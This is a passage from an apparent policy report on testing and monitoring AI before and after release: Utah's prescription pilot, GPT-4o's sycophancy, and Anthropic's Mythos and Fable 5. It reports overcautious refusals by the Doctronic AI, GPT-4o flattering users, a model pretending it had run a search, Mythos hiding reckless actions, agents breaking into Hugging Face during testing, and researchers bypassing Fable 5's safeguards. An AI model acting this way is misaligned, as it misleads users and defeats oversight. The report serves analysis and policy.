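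The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the board's role is advisory. In May, Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the call for suspension, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) asked for strong safeguards.

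Officials had a good answer for the first phase, when the extra risk to patients was small, but the board's argument is stronger for the later phases. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which are on the list and become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Drug Topics (2026), a magazine for pharmacists, noted that the system cannot take the blood pressure of someone renewing a drug for high blood pressure. Patients may not know that they have an ulcer or a high reading, and careful questioning would not reveal it. But doctors also renew many prescriptions without seeing the patient, so the fair comparison is with what doctors do now, which is often less than the board described.

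Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thought Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the launch. Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 online consultations, which found that the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 per cent of cases, but diagnosis is a different task from renewing a prescription. Doctronic could easily have run a silent trial by having the AI assess patients who were already seeing its doctors for renewals and comparing its decisions with the doctors'. The first phase of the pilot is similar, except that the doctor sees the AI's recommendation before deciding and may be inclined to go along with it.

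It is also unclear whether Utah had the authority to allow this on its own. A state can suspend its own rules on who may practise medicine, but not federal law on medical devices. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA says it has not authorised any AI chatbot. The federal exemption for decision support covers software that advises a professional, so it would be hard to apply once renewals go out without a professional seeing them first.

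### Results so far

About three months into the pilot, the state knew of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have solid evidence of any benefits because it had planned to measure most of them later.

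Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72. The first doctor agreed with about 66 of those and wanted more information about the other 6 or so. A second doctor would have approved most of these, leaving about 2 that neither doctor would have approved on the information given. Where the AI had clinical reasons for not recommending renewal, doctors judged it overcautious 31 per cent of the time.

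These are good results for a first phase, but the sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about something, the doctor reading its summary might miss it too, and the case would count as agreement. The state has since started an independent review.

A few hundred patients also cannot rule out rare harm. If the system made a serious error once in every 500 patients, the chance of seeing at least one among the first 250 would be only about 40 per cent. By the end of the second phase, after 1,250 patients, the chance would be about 92 per cent. The second phase is therefore a real test, but by then the patient may have the medicine before a doctor looks at the case.

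Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors had found it overcautious. Patients would then get their medicines more easily. But doctors checked the cautious version in the first phase, and one that approves more renewals could make different mistakes. The FDA's change control plans address this by setting the tests for an update in advance. Utah could do the same by returning the system to full review for a set number of patients after any such change.

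The pilot has already led to new safeguards. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should be required to have access to patients' health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, then listed stronger requirements on records and continuity of care, clearer terms on liability, and the removal of one drug from the pilot's list. The Associated Press later reported that the state had removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats. Officials also set up a working group with the board. Doctors could have raised most of the objections behind these changes before the launch if the state had asked the board, so the changes are weak evidence for learning by use.

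Doctronic was still in the first phase in August, seven months after the launch, although the company had said in July that it expected to automate renewals fully soon. Staying in that phase was cautious. The state moved faster with another company, Nolla Health, which it allowed in the autumn to use AI to write first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a similar design, in which doctors approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients, then review those for the next 500 daily, after the AI has issued them. An acne cream is less dangerous than a blood thinner, so the shorter first phase is reasonable. But the slides also mention about 40 further proposals. Each will need people to read its monthly reports, and without enough of them the pilots will be unsupervised deployments.

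### What each gate leaves to monitoring

| Gate | What it tests | What it leaves to monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI's randomised trial | Whether screening with one version of the AI finds more cancers and misses no more | Later versions, other countries' programmes, and how radiologists use the tool when they have a choice |
| 510(k) clearance | Whether a device resembles one already on sale and performs as well, often on stored data | Effects on doctors' decisions and on patients' health |
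| Change control plan | Whether an expected update passes tests agreed in advance | Faults that those tests do not cover |
| Utah's pilot | Whether doctors agree with the AI's early decisions | Rare errors, facts the AI never collected, and whether patients benefit |

The later monitoring can find more mistakes if doctors review a larger share of renewals. Suppose that in the third phase Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals a month and a software change causes a mistake in 1 of every 100, so that ten patients a month get a wrong renewal. Doctors who reviewed a random 5 per cent of renewals would have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake in the first month. With a 10 per cent sample, the chance would be about 63 per cent. They could catch more by reviewing a larger share of renewals for the riskiest drugs, and by going back to checking every renewal for a few weeks after each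 update.

How well monitoring works also depends on who does it. Vara monitored its own AI during PRAIM, manufacturers start most device recalls themselves, and Doctronic supplies the doctors and the monthly reports in Utah. The company usually has the best data and can fix a fault fastest, but it loses money if the monitoring finds problems. The gates produced at least some evidence from outside the companies. Swedish researchers ran MASAI with public and charitable money, and Utah asked for an independent check of Doctronic's figures. Once a product is past the gate, a hospital or state has to keep paying for such checks itself.

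## OpenAI's releases from GPT-2 to GPT-4o

No regulator had to approve ChatGPT before OpenAI released it. The company tests its own models, decides when to release them and monitors how people use them. It can change a model running on its own servers within hours. In 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months because people might misuse it. It now argues that releasing models and learning from their use is part of making them safe.

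### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. Because larger versions wrote more reliably, OpenAI released them one at a time and studied the risks in the months between releases.

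| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | It feared misuse of the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Online talk of misusing GPT-2 had declined |
| August | 774 million | In one group of readers, 72 per cent found its news articles credible, against 83 per cent for real ones |
| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

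Outside partners did some of the research. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10, and the three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, in order of size. The largest version scored only slightly higher than the next largest, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. A centre at the Middlebury Institute that studies extremism retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, which meant that extremists could too. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the largest version's output, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would probably need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy to work. If a detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of human writing, it will flag 50,000 genuine posts a day on a site that gets a million of them.

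OpenAI released the full model anyway, partly because nobody seemed to be misusing the smaller ones. But its staff mostly watched public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that state-backed groups are much harder to observe. The comparison of credibility scores has a different weakness, because a company that compares each version only with the previous one can move from a harmless model to a dangerous one in steps that each look small.

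Holding GPT-2 back was also becoming less effective. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it. A student in Munich decided not to publish a copy after talking to other researchers, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that it was possible. Nvidia had trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the delay in releasing GPT-2 was meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2, but the paper suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access to a model, since testers chosen by the developer might worry about losing access if they published unflattering results.

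Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that many academics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging the company to release the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now partly agrees: in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the fear "a misplaced worry" but credits it with leading the company to its present approach. The critics were probably right about GPT-2. But if they had been wrong, nobody could have recalled the model after its release, while caution made researchers wait nine months for the largest version.

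### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a system, studies how people use it and improves the safeguards as it goes. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at intellectual work generally, to arrive in a sudden leap, but now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is gradual, OpenAI argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because experience with each system helps to make the next one safe. Real use exposes kinds of misuse that laboratory staff did not predict, and society has time to adjust to each system before a stronger one arrives.

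Gans's model similarly supports adopting AI when only use can reveal its harms. OpenAI's argument also depends on lessons from one model applying to the next. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the approach works best when a company releases models often, with small changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would always differ so little. OpenAI itself calls the lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, objected that harmful abilities could reach the public before anyone had dealt with them.

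Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and worked on GPT-2's release, disputed the company's account of its past. He said that the 2019 release had been iterative, with OpenAI sharing lessons at each step, and that nobody had based it on a belief in sudden leaps. His larger complaint was that the company seemed to want overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would slow down, "otherwise, just keep shipping". Thierer and Tutt disagree about the burden of proof in much the same way, but OpenAI decided for itself where the burden lay for GPT-2 and its successors.

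OpenAI's current policy is more cautious than the slogan suggests. Altman promises to err on the side of caution when the company is uncertain and to relax limits as evidence comes in. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a release also needs limited access at first, close monitoring and a way to pause or roll back. When staff tried a model that could work alone for long periods, they saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, strengthened the safeguards and then restored limited use.

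That is a staged release, which is far more careful than giving everyone a new model at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follows a similar order, from contained research to monitored internal use to public release. The company also requires stronger safeguards for models with advanced hacking abilities. In June, the US government asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns.

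### The update that flattered users

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in May 2024. An update in April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

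The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as correctness and safety. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them, so the new signal probably encouraged flattery. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

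The company then put the update through its usual checks.

| Check | What it measured | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Performance on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing on sycophancy, which they did not track |
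| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test, comparing a small group of users on the new version with others on the old | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to evaluate it, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in both. Epic's use of antibiotic orders had similarly made its sepsis model look better than it was.

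None of the expert testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their vague unease against good numbers and launched the update because users had liked it. It later admitted that this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, says the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

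The company then changed its release checks. It began adding tests for sycophancy and promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to let volunteers test some releases early, and said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. As at Penda's clinics, the people who learned of the fault could fix it themselves. Because OpenAI acted quickly, this is the clearest case of a frontier lab turning a failure in use into a new safeguard.

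A rollback can't undo a decision that someone made because a chatbot encouraged it. OpenAI has not published an estimate of such harm. Its legal troubles cover much more than one week. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) reports a mother's claim that ChatGPT encouraged her 24-year-old daughter's suicidal thoughts. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* describes lawsuits by eight states over ChatGPT's safety.

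### Whether a gate would have caught the flattery

OpenAI could have discovered this fault without relying on its 500 million users. Its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Its researchers were also studying how models mirror people and how people come to rely on them emotionally, but the company had not made that work part of its release checks.

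OpenAI could have run a simple test for flattery by showing the model the same weak business plan many times, half the time as the user's own idea and half the time as a stranger's. A model that praised the plan much more when it belonged to the user would fail. The flattery was obvious within a weekend of real use, so a few hundred such comparisons would probably have revealed it. A gate could therefore have caught the fault using what the company already knew, if someone had thought to include the test.

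The right test is easier to identify after a failure, because a model can go wrong in many ways. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well. If that happens often, blocking every update that feels slightly off would delay many good ones. OpenAI also learned from people's use of ChatGPT that more of them were asking it for deeply personal advice than the company had realized, which makes flattery much more dangerous. Tests of the model could not have shown this.

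*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that depends less on testers thinking of the right question. It is in effect a silent trial on past conversations. OpenAI's researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove everything after one of the user's messages and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Software then counts known kinds of misbehaviour and looks for new ones.

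The researchers tested the method on several GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations. They looked at misbehaviours that had become at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Where they could compare the two methods, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. It would also have revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

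The forecasts can still be badly wrong. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would show the calculator fault 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, its forecasts for that model were on average no better than assuming nothing would change. The simulation would also probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. It checks only one reply at a time, though flattery may do more harm over months.

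Nobody has published a test of the method on the April update. But the method supports OpenAI's case for iterative deployment in one respect, because the company could build this gate only after people had used its earlier models. Outsiders can run a weaker version on a public collection of chats. About 64 per cent of the time, that version correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more.

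### Removing GPT-4o and bringing it back

OpenAI withdrew the April update after a few days. It had much more trouble withdrawing GPT-4o itself, which people had been using for over a year. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but restored it for paying subscribers after users objected. In its account of the final retirement, OpenAI (2026) says that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas to other models, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI then gave its newer models more personality and let users adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm.

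The second attempt came in stages.

| Date | Access that ended or was due to end |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | Ordinary ChatGPT conversations |
| 3 April 2026 | Custom assistants built by business and education customers |
| 23 October 2026 | The original May 2024 version, for developers |
| 14 January 2027 | Remaining versions for developers, who connect their own software to the model |

The February and April dates come from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The October date comes from 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign to save the model, and the last date from Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). If OpenAI keeps to this schedule, the full withdrawal will come 17 months after the first attempt, though engineering problems did not cause the delay.

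OpenAI justified the February retirement by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how much people wanted it. *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that only paying subscribers had regained access to the model. If OpenAI counted all users, most of them could not have chosen it. Even 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people. Days before the deadline, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were trying to make replacements.

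The users' attachment to GPT-4o also makes their feedback a less reliable guide to correcting it. The Decoder notes that the model was known for its people-pleasing style, even after the April rollback. The people most affected by this fault may be the ones who most want to keep the model. Withdrawing it takes away something they value, and OpenAI would be wrong to ignore that loss. But their objections are no better evidence that the model is safe than the A/B test ratings were.

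OpenAI now lets organisations keep some older models for a limited time while they adapt their work, according to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. This makes it easier to switch models, but customers may put off the move until the extra time is nearly over, as some Pentagon staff did with Claude.

### Weights that nobody can recall

量子位 reported that in October 2026 a supporter of GPT-4o proposed that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights, without its training data or methods. People could then run the model themselves, and OpenAI would not have to maintain it. The supporter asked why a model obsolete enough to retire is still too valuable to release. One answer is that OpenAI could not take the weights back. In April 2025 it replaced a faulty version for every ChatGPT user in about a day. If people had been running their own copies, OpenAI could have published a corrected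 version but could not have made anyone install it.

GPT-2's staged release had this limitation at every step. OpenAI could use what it learned from one size to decide whether to release the next, but it could not withdraw a size that was already public. If Middlebury's researchers had found real extremists using the 774-million version, OpenAI could have withheld the largest version but could not have recalled the copies already in circulation. In Gans's model, even an optimist should adopt more slowly when a release cannot be undone.

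A company can also lose control of weights it means to keep private for a while. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. A company that plans to study a model in hosted use before publishing it therefore needs good security.

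In August 2025, the same month it restored GPT-4o, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Safeguards in an open model offer limited protection because anyone with the weights can try to train them away, so OpenAI's safety policy calls for testing how a malicious person could modify such a model. Before the release, OpenAI researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking and at dangerous tasks in biology. They reported that the retrained model was still weaker than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level, and that it added little to what other open models could do.

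This was a better gate for an irreversible release than testing the model as shipped, because it measured what an attacker could turn the model into. But it covered only two kinds of danger, and attackers can keep trying for years with methods that did not exist in 2025. The comparison with other open models has the same weakness as GPT-2's credibility scores, since each new model may add only a little to what is already public but then stays public itself.

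## Claude Mythos and government testing before release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to offer to the public. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi called it the first such case since GPT-2, which OpenAI had held back because of a much vaguer fear. Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it to organisations that could repair those flaws, and within weeks the US government was expanding its tests of unreleased models.

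### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic had used Mythos to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem, and a criminal with the same model could have found both flaws.

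Anthropic says its written safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos. The decision was voluntary, so a competitor could have sold a similar model.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse). Much of the internet runs on this code, a large share of which volunteers maintain.

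Anthropic expected other developers to reach Mythos's level soon and wanted defenders to repair as many flaws as possible before then. The benefits office in the worked example has a different reason to wait, since it needs to learn whether its tool is good. Anthropic already knew what Mythos could do and was trying to reduce the damage such a model could cause once many people had one, so the delay helped only to the extent that people repaired flaws during it.

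### From 50 organisations to the public

| Date in 2026 | Access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview goes to about 50 organisations |
| Early June | Anthropic adds more organisations to Glasswing |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on public sale with safeguards, and Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 with fewer |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches both off after a US government order |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
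| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for one of three tiers of access to models including Mythos 5.1 |
| November | Anthropic announces Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

*Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) describes the early June expansion. The October terms also cover later models, so approved security professionals should be able to use Mythos 5.2 as well.

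Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those that appear to involve hacking or most kinds of biology and chemistry. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, and said they flagged requests in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

Nine weeks after withholding a whole model, Anthropic was therefore withholding only some uses of one. The public loses much less this way. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 finished a code change in a day that would have taken a team more than two months by hand, and such work doesn't involve hacking. But the approach works only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls.

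### Whether defenders used the time well

Large organisations made good use of it. By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's first update on the project. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

The volunteers who maintain open-source software had a harder time. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and by the same date maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. Some asked the company to slow down.

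Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for this open-source work and a list of individual flaws. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, reviewed the list and reached a harsher verdict in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Open-source flaws at 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
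| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a check | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger, by VulnCheck's count | 217 |

According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), VulnCheck counted another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. By these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws Anthropic reported, compared with 12 per cent by Anthropic's own figures.

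According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), Anthropic's 629 includes every patch that maintainers released, even if they never replied to the report, while the 217 are only the entries with the status "fixed". This difference weakens VulnCheck's claim that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes since September. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's report, had noted an Anthropic total of 421 patches two months earlier in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), so Anthropic's count had risen by 208.

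But over the same two months the number of flaws reported to maintainers rose by about 2,800, so the backlog is growing on either count. If maintainers kept patching about 20 a week, they would need roughly four years to clear the reports still open in November.

Some of those reports do not need a patch. Anthropic's headline accuracy of 94.2 per cent covers only the findings that outside firms checked, a sixth of the total, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not think worth fixing. The company sent 3,225 reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything at once. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of what it finds. In September, among flaws that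 both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

Garrity also argues that the danger was exaggerated, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he credits to Anthropic. That is weak evidence, since exploitation would also be low if people had patched the flaws in time.

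The ledger covers the part of Glasswing with the fewest people to make repairs. Cornelißen points out that it omits any fixes companies such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products. Cornelißen also runs a much smaller scanning project, which checks every finding before reporting it. He says maintainers have fixed the problems in 80 per cent of its 120 reports.

The delay seems to have helped organisations with paid security staff far more than it helped volunteers. Anthropic says human review is the limiting step, yet it offered free use of the model worth 25 times its donations. Spending more of that money on people to check reports and write patches would probably have done more good than withholding Mythos for longer.

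### How long the head start lasted

There was hardly any head start for simple flaws. Anthropic wrote in May that many models already on sale could find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. In June it tested Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, on the flaws that researchers had got Fable 5 to identify, and Kimi could identify them too.

Mythos's real advantage was in finding difficult flaws and turning them into working attacks, and its lead over rival American labs may have lasted less than three months. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the staggered release of GPT-5.6, which the government had requested, began in late June with a small set of approved customers. That was about 11 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The request suggests that officials considered GPT-5.6 similarly dangerous,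 but it does not measure what the model could do.

It is harder to say when open-weight models caught up, because Kimi's result on simple flaws does not show that it could match Mythos on difficult ones. But the best open-weight models have trailed the leading labs' models by months, and maintainers would need years to clear their backlog at the present rate. Many reported flaws will probably still be unfixed when anyone can download a model able to exploit them.

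### American tests before release

The main federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It had announced similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards.

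On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that added a second process. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to fall under the process. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026).

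Taking part is voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or advance clearance. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the order is a reduced version of a draft that Trump rejected hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May.

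Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that in August the administration told a handful of technology companies it would not publish the finished framework. Outsiders therefore don't know what counts as a bad result or what officials would do about one, though they do know which agencies run the tests and roughly how long those agencies have.

### The recall of Fable 5

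On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter did not specify the security concern.

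The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tried could produce the same code, including much weaker ones. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. It reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the recall look unnecessary.

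More testing before release might not have prevented the recall. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had already helped Anthropic attack the safeguards for thousands of hours. Anthropic had also said at launch that someone would probably find a way round them.

Officials and the company had never agreed on how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon finding would have scored low on the first of these, because weaker models could do the same. If officials had agreed to such a scale in May, users might have avoided almost three weeks without the model.

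The tests are voluntary, unlike the export controls. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the new framework as voluntary "in form". Declining a test may make a company look as if it has something to hide, but accepting one may give officials the evidence for an order like June's.

### The European Commission's powers

EU law specifies more of the possible consequences. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Under the AI Act, it can also ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to withdraw or recall a model.

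The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and manage the risks themselves. Developers may then put the models on sale without the Commission's prior approval, so its strongest powers work more like a product recall than a check before release.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, the NSA and other agencies | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses |
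| Must developers cooperate? | No | Yes |
| When officials test | Before release, and sometimes after | Mainly after release |
| Are the rules public? | Not the new framework or its tests | The legal duties are |
| After a bad result | No published rule, but Commerce used export controls in June | Changes to the model, limits on its sale, a recall or a fine |

### Models at work before release

Neither system does much about a model that its developer is already using. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement on 7 April, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the company's safety report. A 30-day government review ending on the day of the announcement would have started 12 days after the staff got the model.

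Anthropic says, in a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, that it came to use Mythos broadly, often with more access and less human involvement than earlier models had. The company thought the model was unusually reliable, but in rare cases Mythos took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions of the model sometimes seemed to hide this. A test for public release would come too late to prevent damage to the developer's own systems during internal use.

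Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation group METR investigated the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). No customer had asked the agents to break in, and a rule about when OpenAI may sell a model would not have stopped them.

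European officials and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such cases. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Some lawyers respond that the Act exempts research. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The break-in does not clearly fit either category, because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated but their actions had real-world effects.

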